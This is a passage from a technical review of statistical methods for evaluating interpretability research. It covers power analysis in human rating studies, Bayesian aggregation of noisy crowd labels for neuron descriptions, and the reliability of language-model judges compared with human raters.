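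If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across these shared features, the minimum detectable difference is 0.22 points. But if the four people's preferences for a method have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the minimum rises to 0.36, and adding features could not bring it below 0.28. Even with the labels hidden, these preferences could be strong if the methods produce recognisably different styles of image. The paper describes the study as a pilot, which is appropriate for a panel of four.

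This limit falls with more raters. To reduce author bias, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 students without specialised knowledge of interpretability, who each spent about two hours rating SAE features and neurons. With the same spread of preferences, 16 raters would lower the limit from 0.28 to 0.14 points.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) recruited 42 people on Prolific, who had to pass a screening test, to answer intruder questions and give ratings. The intruder test covered every concept that each method had extracted in seven tasks, so luck in the choice of concepts could not affect the result. The result still applies only to those sets of concepts.

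The human evaluation in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers far more features. The researchers collected people's preferences on 1,000 pairs of neurons to test an automatic score of how consistently a neuron responds to a single concept. If such a score agrees with people on 80% of the pairs, the margin of error is only 2.5 percentage points, assuming the pairs are independent. It would be wider if the same neurons appear in many pairs. The researchers said they would release the preferences and each neuron's 16 most activating images, so others could test their own scores on the same pairs.

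### Reporting what a study can detect

Few papers report the smallest difference they could have detected. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies, published between 2012 and 2022, in which people judged explanations of AI systems. Of the 126 studies that used only quantitative methods, 111 (88%) reported no power analysis. Peters and Carman also accepted much weaker justifications for sample size, such as copying earlier studies or having limited funds, but 194 of the 220 papers gave no justification of any kind.

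Some of these researchers may have done a power analysis without mentioning it, though Peters and Carman think this unlikely because reporting one would have strengthened the researchers' papers. Small exploratory studies may not need a power analysis, but researchers described their work that way in only 11 papers.

Peters and Carman found that 150 of 220 papers made claims about people or users in general. Only 23 of these 150 papers (15%) justified their sample size. Papers with narrower conclusions did so even less often (3 of 70, or 4%).

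The survey measured sample size by the number of participants, but a power statement for a comparison of features also has to include the number of features.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) counted items in this way in the power analysis for *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They studied counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. On Prolific, 167 people rated 85 explanations from three datasets, and the researchers checked whether seven automatic metrics agreed with the ratings. They collected 2,004 sets of ratings but based their power analysis on the 25 or 30 explanations in each dataset. They report 80% power to detect correlations of at least 0.50 between a metric and the ratings. For smaller effects, when all seven metrics together predict the ratings, they state that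 detecting a model that explains 30% of the variation would take about 42 explanations per dataset, and 15% would take about 89.

A reader can check such a statement. For a correlation r and n explanations, the usual method transforms r into

z = ½ × log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.50 gives a z of 0.55. With 30 explanations this is 2.85 standard errors, just above the 2.80 needed for 80% power. With 25 explanations it is only 2.58, and the power of a two-sided test is about 73%. For the smallest dataset, the minimum detectable correlation is therefore closer to 0.53.

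Liedeker and colleagues argue that this sensitivity is sufficient because a metric that could replace human ratings would show a large correlation, while one with a correlation below 0.30 would be of little use. Their argument leaves out metrics with correlations between 0.30 and 0.50, which might still help researchers narrow down a long list of explanations. With 30 explanations, the study had about 60% power to detect a correlation of 0.40. To detect a correlation of 0.30, it would have needed about 85 explanations per dataset. The study had 85 in total, but the correlations differed so much between datasets that a pooled figure would be hard to interpret.

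Noise in the ratings also makes useful metrics harder to detect. Liedeker and colleagues describe the reliability of their averaged ratings as modest. A measured correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of that reliability. If the reliability were 0.6, a metric would need a correlation of about 0.65 with the explanations' true quality to show a correlation of 0.50 in the data.

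## Correcting noisy crowd labels of neuron descriptions

Noisy ratings do the most damage when raters are looking for something rare. *Beyond Top Activations*, whose latest version appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, tackles this problem for written descriptions of neurons in image networks. It scores a description by the correlation between the crowdworkers' labels and the neuron's activations:

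correlation = average over all images of [(a − mean of a) / SD of a] × [(c − mean of c) / SD of c]

Here *a* is the activation, *c* is the label, from 0 (concept absent) to 1 (present), and SD is the standard deviation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, three of the same researchers had tested 18 possible measures by deleting half of the correct labels or adding extra ones. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change, and correlation was one of only five that passed both tests.

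However, correlation requires a label for every image. The study uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Labelling all 50,000 images for a single description would cost about $600.

### Why errors matter most for rare concepts

To measure crowdworkers' error rate, the researchers chose ten neurons whose concepts have ImageNet labels to check against. Nine people labelled each of 600 images per neuron, and about 23% of their labels were wrong. The first version of the study, from 2025, used five neurons with 300 images each and reported an error rate of 13%.

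Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept. A rater with a 23% error rate will correctly mark about 8 of them, but will also wrongly mark about 228 of the other 990. A rater with a 13% error rate would mark about 9 correctly and still mark about 129 wrongly.

The next table shows how rater errors affect the measured correlation for a perfect description. The neuron is active on exactly the images that contain the concept, so its true correlation is 1. Raters make independent errors 23% of the time.

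| Labels | Concept in 10% of images | In 1% | In 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Majority of three raters | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Three raters, combined with Bayes' rule | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

A single ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images. A perfect description of a neuron for one kind of beetle could therefore score lower than a mediocre description of a neuron for dogs. This gives an unfair advantage to methods that produce broad descriptions. The real effect is probably smaller than in the table, because people seldom mistake a car for a beetle and make most of their errors on similar-looking images.

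### Combining votes with Bayes' rule

Catch trials can remove some careless raters, but the remaining raters still make mistakes. The study's solution, Bayesian Rating Aggregation, replaces a simple vote count with the probability that the concept is present. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after voting = odds before voting × [(1 − η) / η]^(yes votes − no votes)

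Here η is the error rate. If the concept is in 1% of images, the odds that an image contains it are 1 to 99 before voting. With η = 0.23, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.35, and each "no" divides them by the same number. Two "yes" votes give odds of 11.2 to 99, a probability of 10%.

| Votes, all "yes" | Probability with 23% errors | Probability with 13% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% |
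| 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% |
| 4 | 56% | 95% |

If two of three raters say "yes", a majority vote treats the concept as certainly present. Bayes' rule gives the concept a probability of only 3%, because the "no" cancels out one "yes", leaving only one "yes" as evidence. This is why Bayes' rule does better than majority vote in the table of correlations, especially for rare concepts.

The probability before voting is called the prior. In the simplest version of its method, *Beyond Top Activations* uses a "uniform" prior of 5% for every image and description, and it found that anything from 2% to 20% worked well. That makes sense because a different prior mostly rescales the labels, and rescaling doesn't change the correlation. In the example with a concept in 1% of images, using the correct prior of 1% instead of 5% would raise the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.36.

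The other form uses SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, to set a separate prior for each image. If SigLIP gives an image a 40% chance of showing a beetle, two "yes" votes and one "no" raise that chance to 69%. If SigLIP gives it a 0.1% chance, even three "yes" votes raise it to only 4%.

The formula assumes that raters make errors independently and equally often on every image, but the raters' level of agreement suggests that they did not. Under this assumption, with a 23% error rate, Fleiss' kappa could not exceed 0.29, but it was 0.395 for the nine raters. Either wrong "yes" votes and wrong "no" votes were not equally likely, or raters tended to be wrong about the same images. In the second case, three "yes" votes on a confusing image are weaker evidence than the formula implies. The researchers also tried a model with a separate error rate for each image and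 description, but it did slightly worse, perhaps because nine votes are too few to estimate that rate.

Better raters would help too. Three of the authors labelled 150 images for each of the same ten neurons and reached a kappa of 0.774. In the main study, crowdworkers reached only 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other. Part of the disagreement came from descriptions such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't sensibly match to images.

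### Choosing which images to show

A random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no image of a given ImageNet class. The study therefore uses importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

The correlation is an average of products, one per image, and images with large products affect it most. Ideally, an image's chance of selection would be proportional to the size of its product. The researchers know the activations but not the labels, so they use SigLIP's guesses in place of the labels. They draw 80% of the sample this way and 20% uniformly. Each selected image then gets a weight:

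weight = chance under uniform sampling / actual chance

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 images look promising, and the guided part of the procedure gives them half of its probability. A sample of 180 will contain about 72 of them, compared with an average of 1.8 under uniform sampling. Each promising image gets a weight of 0.025 and every other image a weight of 1.66, so the 72 promising images together count as about 1.8 images, the same as under uniform sampling.

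The uniform part protects against SigLIP's mistakes. An image that SigLIP wrongly rules out still has at least a fifth of its normal chance of selection, and no weight can exceed 5.

However, importance sampling magnifies some rater errors. In the example, a false "yes" on an unpromising image counts 67 times as much as a "yes" on a promising one. Bayes' rule helps to limit the effect of these errors, particularly with SigLIP's prior, which is low for most unpromising images. The two techniques work much better together than separately. In a simulation with 23% errors, *Beyond Top Activations* found that Bayes' rule alone required 25 times as many ratings as the combination to reach the same accuracy, and uniform sampling with majority votes required 40 times as many.

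### How much the techniques save

The claimed savings have shrunk since the first version, which reported about 30 times fewer images and 5 times fewer ratings per image, and put the cost of the main study at $720 instead of $108,000. A workshop poster by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, claimed a total saving of about 60 times, from $45,000 to $800. The *Beyond Top Activations* abstract for CVPR gives a reduction of 13 times from sampling, 3 times from combining votes and 40 times overall.

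The benefit of guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept, so it will vary between studies. *Beyond Top Activations* measured this with 180 images per neuron, using a recognition score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives each error as a fraction of the true correlation.

| SigLIP's recognition score | Neurons | Error with uniform sampling | Error with guided sampling |
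|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling saves a lot for the half of the neurons in the last row and almost nothing for those in the first row. Researchers who study medical images or abstract features of language models will probably save less unless they have a model that recognises their concepts.

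### Did Linear Explanations really win?

The main study compared five methods for describing neurons. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but the study limited it to one concept. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are also fairly simple, while DnD and MAIA rely on large language models. Each method described the same 100 random neurons from each of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The CVPR version used three raters for each of 180 images, instead of two for each of 90. This produced 540 ratings per description and cost $2,160 for 1,000 descriptions.

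Linear Explanations came first on both networks whichever way the researchers combined the votes, but its lead over the runner-up varied a lot. The figures in brackets show the lead in standard errors, treating the two methods' errors as independent.

| Labels | ResNet-50: first and second | ViT-B-16: first and second |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.122 and 0.098 (1.6) | 0.121 and 0.104 (0.8) |
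| Uniform prior | 0.126 and 0.102 (1.7) | 0.102 and 0.093 (0.5) |
| SigLIP prior | 0.180 and 0.147 (3.5) | 0.245 and 0.157 (3.3) |

In the first version, the lead was about 1.2 standard errors on each network with the uniform prior, and 2.1 and 1.8 standard errors on the two networks with the SigLIP prior. The revised study therefore strengthens the evidence for a winner only when SigLIP helps set the labels.

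With the uniform prior and results averaged over the two networks, Linear Explanations leads MAIA by 3.8 standard errors, INVERT by 2.8 and DnD by 2.6, but CLIP-Dissect by only 1.4. The human labels thus support a win over three of the four other methods. MAIA scored lower than Linear Explanations even though it needed about 255 hours of computing to describe every neuron in the ResNet-50 layer, compared with one hour for Linear Explanations and five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

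The standard errors come from the spread of scores across neurons, so they avoid the mistake of counting every rating as independent evidence. But they treat each method as if it had described its own set of neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, such as trains and invertebrates, will get low scores from every method, and a paired analysis removes this shared variation. If the methods' scores have a correlation of r across neurons, the standard error of the gap is

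√(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two methods' standard errors. On ResNet-50 with the uniform prior, these are 0.011 for Linear Explanations and 0.009 for CLIP-Dissect. With r = 0.5, the lead would grow from 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors and become significant. In fact, a correlation of about 0.26 would be enough. On ViT-B-16, the gap is so small that r would have to be about 0.96.

The researchers instead used a two-sample t-test, which ignores the pairing. Some of their p-values also don't match their published averages and standard errors. For Linear Explanations against INVERT on ResNet-50, they report p = 0.0079 with the uniform prior and p = 0.0098 with the SigLIP prior, but the averages and standard errors imply about 0.06 and 0.0006 in a two-sided test. Neither rounding nor a one-sided test can explain discrepancies this large. A paired analysis of the individual neuron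 scores would be more reliable.

### Does SigLIP favour a method that uses SigLIP?

Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to predict which images contain each candidate concept, then chooses a concept whose predicted labels fit the neuron's activations. The study also uses a different size of SigLIP to select images and set priors. If both sizes make the same mistakes, the evaluation could give wrong descriptions high scores.

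Suppose a neuron responds to mossy rocks, and SigLIP tends to detect mountain goats in pictures of such rocks. Linear Explanations might then describe it as a mountain goat neuron. If SigLIP gives a picture of bare rocks a 95% chance of containing a goat, and two of three raters correctly say "no", the final probability of a goat is still 85%. If all three say "no", it is 34%.

The researchers' main reply is that the ranking hardly changes with another model. When they took the priors from SigLIP 2, a newer and larger model, Linear Explanations still led the runner-up by 2.9 standard errors on each network. This is only modestly reassuring, because two closely related models may well share mistakes. A prior from a less similar model would be a better test. The researchers tried priors from two such models, CLIP and DINOv3, when they measured the accuracy of their techniques, but the alternative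 ranking they report uses SigLIP 2.

The scores themselves offer another clue. The next table shows how much each method's average rose when the SigLIP prior replaced the uniform one.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 43% | 141% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 33% | 68% |
| INVERT | 51% | 83% |
| DnD | 17% | 31% |
| MAIA | 13% | 126% |

INVERT gained more than Linear Explanations on ResNet-50, and MAIA, which used GPT-4o, more than doubled its score on ViT-B-16. This suggests that the prior did not only reward methods that use SigLIP. More accurate labels should also raise scores somewhat, since noise pushes correlations towards zero. But on ViT-B-16, the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect grew from 0.008 to 0.088, so nearly all of it depends on SigLIP's contribution. We can't tell from the data how much of that increase comes from correcting noise and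 how much from the prior favouring methods that use SigLIP.

Guided sampling is less of a concern because the weights correct for it. SigLIP can still make some methods' scores more precise than others', because the sampling error is much smaller for concepts it recognises well. Researchers can avoid this by using only activations to choose images. The study found this less efficient than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling.

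The paper also reports a test that uses neither crowdworkers nor SigLIP's priors. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the class name, then measured how well its activations identified that class. Linear Explanations scored highest on all three collections, but on one it scored 0.727 against 0.726 for CLIP-Dissect. These results give the ranking some independent support, though the paper gives no standard errors for them.

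More ratings would allow a direct answer. In the validation data, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, and human ratings alone became the best option above roughly 1,000. The main study collected 540, so its purely human scores may be less accurate than SigLIP's, at least for ImageNet classes, which SigLIP classifies well. At 0.4 cents per rating, 1,000 ratings would cost $4 per description instead of $2.16. The researchers could also add to the human study the version of Linear Explanations that uses labelled images instead of SigLIP. They left it out, although it had the second-highest automatic score on ViT-B-16. If it also beat CLIP-Dissect on purely human labels, SigLIP could not be the reason.

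## Language models as additional raters

In *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP only helped to interpret people's labels. In most evaluations of features today, a language model answers the questions itself, mainly because it costs little. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* put 5,640 intruder questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for $28.76, about half a cent each. Hoyle and colleagues paid people 7.5 cents per question for easier ones about single words.

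Researchers can also start every question in a fresh context, so that a model's earlier answers about a feature don't influence later ones. Paulo and Belrose did this with their model judges. When they took the test themselves, they could only shuffle the features so that the same one rarely came up several times in a row.

### How closely models agree with people

Paulo and Belrose gave their intruder test to five models and correlated the scores over 56 features.

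| Judge | Correlation with the human scores | Highest correlation with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

With 56 features, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 runs from 0.74 to 0.90, so the ranking of the best four judges is uncertain. All five models are now old, and current ones may do better.

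Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the human scores, which are based on only 10 to 20 questions per feature. The variances estimated earlier for these features imply that the human scores have a reliability of about 0.82. Claude's correlation with the scores a person would get after unlimited questions would then be 0.84/√0.82, or about 0.93.

A correlation doesn't show whether one judge gives higher scores than another. The human scores were usually higher than Claude's, which Paulo and Belrose find reassuring because it suggests the model wasn't using convoluted patterns that people can't see. But this difference can bias a comparison of two methods unless it is equally large for both.

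On other tasks, models are more lenient than people. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a Qwen3 model and three psychologists separately screened 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The model accepted three-quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they rejected almost two-thirds of those it accepted. Cohen's kappa for these counts is only 0.31.

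### Matching answers and a modest correlation

*C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) tested a training penalty that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several features. One model described each feature, and GPT-5-mini used the description to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. To check this procedure, three people wrote their own descriptions of 30 features and made 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. Yet the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

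The match rate is high because most predictions are easy, which is the prevalence problem again. In the paper's sample question, about a feature for round shapes, nine of the 15 passages contain neither "round" nor "circular", and almost any judge would reject them. The correlation depends on how much scores differ between features, and those differences were probably small.

With 15 predictions per feature, a mismatch rate of 2.7% means about 0.4 mismatches per feature, and each one changes the feature's score by 1/15, or 6.7 points. If mismatches raise and lower scores equally often, the difference between a feature's human and model scores has a variance of about 0.4 × 6.7², or 18. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation s, this variance also equals 2s²(1 − r). For r = 0.74, s is about 6 points, which is less than the 6.7 points that one prediction is worth. Because scores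 vary so little between features, about two mismatches for every five features are enough to lower the correlation to 0.74.

The methods' averages were also close together. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, C²R averaged 92.4% and the closest other method 92.1%, and the larger GPT-5 ranked all five methods in the same order. But the 0.3-point gap is one prediction in about 320, and people and the judge disagreed on one in 37, so the human check can't show which of the two methods people would find clearer. In a separate test with five training runs per method, both averaged 93.1%, which supports the paper's claim that C²R does not significantly affect interpretability.

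### What a judge responds to

In the Boltz-1 study, the judge found 28% of the intruders that came first in the list of five and 40% of those that came last. The researchers shuffled the snippets at random, so this bias adds noise without favouring particular features. If a program always put the intruder last for one method and first for another, the bias would create a false gap of 12 percentage points between the methods.

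The length limit on answers mattered even more. On control features that each track a single amino acid, the judge's accuracy was 17% with a limit of 16 tokens and 97% with a limit of 512. Without such a control, researchers could wrongly conclude that a dictionary's features are incoherent when the judge is badly configured.

Shuffling and longer answers don't help if the judge responds to only one kind of pattern. A simple rule that compares only the highlighted amino acids found 36% of the intruders, slightly more than the judge's 34%. When the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other snippets, the judge's accuracy fell to 15%, no better than guessing. The prompt, which had the judge start from the identity of the amino acids, probably contributed to this. A method that finds many features for single amino acids would score well with this judge, and could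 outscore a method whose features depend on context, such as a zinc-binding site, even if biologists found both equally coherent.

Highlighting can also reveal the intruder. When the researchers highlighted random positions in the intruder, a program given only the highlight positions could identify it 80% of the time, because the genuine snippets all had a highlight in the centre. They solved this by copying one of the feature's real highlighting patterns onto the intruder.

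### Why repeated calls are not new raters

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* had each of its two judge models rate every feature three times at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so the three ratings should be nearly identical. Even at a higher temperature, repeated calls only average out the randomness in single answers. A model's bias toward one method's features would remain, as would a human rater's after answering the same questions many times. The paper's standard errors of about 0.2 points are consistent with a sample of 25 features, so it apparently didn't count the repeated calls as extra data.

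Different models are not fully independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the formula for the design effect converts this into an effective number of judges:

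9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

If the average correlation between models stayed the same, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such pair on average. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature had almost no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.9.

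Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. The comparison with models favours people somewhat, because the human majority defines what counts as an error. If all the models interpret a sentence in the same unusual but defensible way, that interpretation counts as a shared mistake under Kohli's measure.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. It also tested whether the judges favoured one side in repeatedly drawn sets of 100 comparisons. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when the test counted every vote separately, compared with 52% when it counted each comparison once. Counting every vote separately is the same error as pooling many answers about a few features.

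### Combining many model scores with a few human ones

A model judge can still make a small human study more precise, even if the model is biased. Suppose a model scores all 2,000 features of a dictionary and averages 58%. People rate a random 100 of these features and average 66%, while the model averages 60% on the same 100. The estimate of the human score for the whole dictionary is the model's overall average plus the average difference between human and model scores:

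58% + (66% − 60%) = 64%

The result is below 66% because, judging by the model's scores, the 100 features were slightly easier than average.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this technique, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a growing number of researchers use it to evaluate AI systems. A later version, PPI++, gives the model's scores a weight λ:

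estimate = human average + λ × (model average on all features − model average on human-rated features)

With λ = 1, this is the same calculation as before. To find the best weight, let σₕ and σₘ be the standard deviations of human and model scores across features, r their correlation, and n the number of human-rated features. If the model has scored very many features, its overall average has almost no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

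(σₕ² − 2λrσₕσₘ + λ²σₘ²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσₕ/σₘ, where it equals σₕ²(1 − r²)/n. The human scores alone have a variance of σₕ²/n, so the best possible gain is

1 / (1 − r²)

For r = 0.84 the gain is 3.4, so 100 human-rated features provide as much information as 340 would without the model. For r = 0.64 the gain is 1.7. The gain also depends on having enough model scores. If humans rate 100 of 1,000 features, a correlation of 0.84 gives a gain of 2.7.

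When human and model scores have equal variance, the simple version with λ = 1 has a gain of 1/[2(1 − r)], so it makes the estimate less precise if their correlation r is below 0.5.

Correlations this low are common when people give single answers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 preferred the same chatbot as people in 68% of comparisons. If people choose each side about half the time, this rate of agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and a gain of only 1.16.

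The same problem affects intruder tests with one human judgment per feature. Much of the variation in single answers is luck, which a model can't predict. The next table shows what each method would need to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power, assuming unlimited model scores. It uses Claude's correlation with the human scores and the earlier variance estimates for Paulo and Belrose's features.

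| Human judgments per feature | Correlation with the model | Gain | Human judgments without the model | Human judgments with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 357 | 286 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 690 | 330 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 3.4 | 1,515 | 450 |

The gain of 3.4 is large only relative to an inefficient design. Collecting 15 judgments per feature with a model's help still takes more human work than collecting one per feature without it. Researchers who already collect one judgment per feature can use a model to reduce the number of judgments by about a fifth. They might save more by giving the model the same questions as the people, since some of the chance variation comes from how easy the questions happen to be.

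### Why each method needs its own correction

Suppose that people would score methods A and B equally, but the model is harsher on B's features.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average over all features | 62% | 55% |
| Average human score minus model score | +3 points | +10 points |
| Corrected score | 65% | 65% |

If researchers pool the human ratings and add the same correction to both methods' scores, the correction cancels out in the difference and the model's false gap of 7 points remains. They therefore need a random human-rated sample from each method and a separate correction calculated from each sample. The correlation in the formula for the gain must also come from features of a single method.

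Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared correction can fail badly. Judges marked two language models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. Fiedler measured a judge's quality as the share of right answers it accepted plus the share of wrong answers it rejected, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0 on average. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's.

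The shared correction that Fiedler tested divides by this quality score, so any error in the score has a larger effect when the judge is poor. In one case, the correction gave a high-confidence result that the better model was worse. In simulations with separate corrections, the 95% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about 95% of the time.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

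Many papers justify using a model as a judge by comparing how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how a network assigns inputs to its specialised parts, had two people and a model label each example. Human–model agreement was similar to human–human agreement. The difference was not significant, but in a small study that doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

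Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose a more informative measure called rater equivalence, the number of people whose combined judgment would do as well as the model's. Researchers score the model against one person at a time and average the results. They score simulated panels of one, two, three or more other people the same way, then find the panel size whose score matches the model's.

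For example, suppose any two people's scores have a correlation of 0.6. The average score of k people then correlates with another person's score at

0.6 × √k / √(1 + 0.6(k − 1))

This correlation is 0.60 for one person, 0.67 for two and 0.70 for three. A model whose scores correlate at 0.69 with those of individual people is therefore equivalent to about two and a half raters. The formula never exceeds 0.77, so no human panel could match a model that reaches 0.80.

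In Paulo and Belrose's smaller set of 40 features, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one labeler's and 0.69 with the other's. The average of 0.78 is below the 0.87 between the two labelers, so by this measure Claude was a less useful rater than a human labeler. The scoring system used by Liu and colleagues also correlated less on average with the two annotators (0.81 and 0.78) than they did with each other. Each comparison used only 40 features, so chance could explain both differences.

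*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a pass-or-fail test for using a language model as a rater. The test needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out one person at a time and check, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. Ties count in favour of both. The model beats a person if its share of favourable items is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, and it passes if it beats at least half of the people.

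The margin reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, and this choice can decide the outcome. Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as each person 80% of the time, and each person does at least as well as the model 85% of the time. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is less than one standard error below the crowdworker margin but 2.5 below the expert margin. On the same data, the model would therefore fail as a replacement for crowdworkers but pass as a replacement for experts.

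This test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls too far. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth, so an alpha of 0.60 can fall to 0.56. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of the combinations passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each model.

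Omar and colleagues recommend their test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass the test when agreement is below 0.1. They also point out that no test based on human labels can detect errors that people and models share.

A model can pass any of these tests and still be biased towards one method, because the tests average over all the items. Running the test separately for each method would help, but a model could pass for both and still score one of them 5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference uses the human ratings to correct this bias. If the human-rated features are a random sample and numerous enough, a poor model only makes the estimate less precise.

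### Should human judgment be the standard?

Paulo and Belrose prefer human scores, which fits their definition of an interpretable feature as one that a person can intuitively understand. The research on correlated errors also supports keeping people involved, because if several models agree that one method's features are clearer, they may all be responding to something that people don't notice or care about.

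Intruder questions and activation predictions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, because the network determines which passages activate a feature. Resnick and colleagues advise researchers to score a judge against the correct answers when they are known. If a language model reliably identifies intruders in a test without giveaway cues, the feature's examples have something in common, even if most people can't see it. This especially matters for specialised features that most crowdworkers don't know enough to judge.

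The Boltz-1 study used no human raters and checked the model's descriptions against databases of known protein properties. For the 17 features that passed the intruder test, every claim about amino acid type held up, as did 11 of the 16 testable claims about context, such as a location at a zinc-binding site. This check is stricter than asking people whether a description sounds plausible, but it only works for properties that biologists have already recorded. It also doesn't show whether a person could recognise the pattern from examples.

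The right standard therefore depends on the claim. Researchers who say that people can understand a method's features need human scores, however accurate the models are. If they only claim that the features follow consistent patterns, a model's correct answers are direct evidence. If a model finds 90% of a feature's intruders and people find 30%, researchers could show people the model's description of the feature and test them on new examples. If their accuracy rises sharply, people can understand the pattern but didn't spot it on their own.
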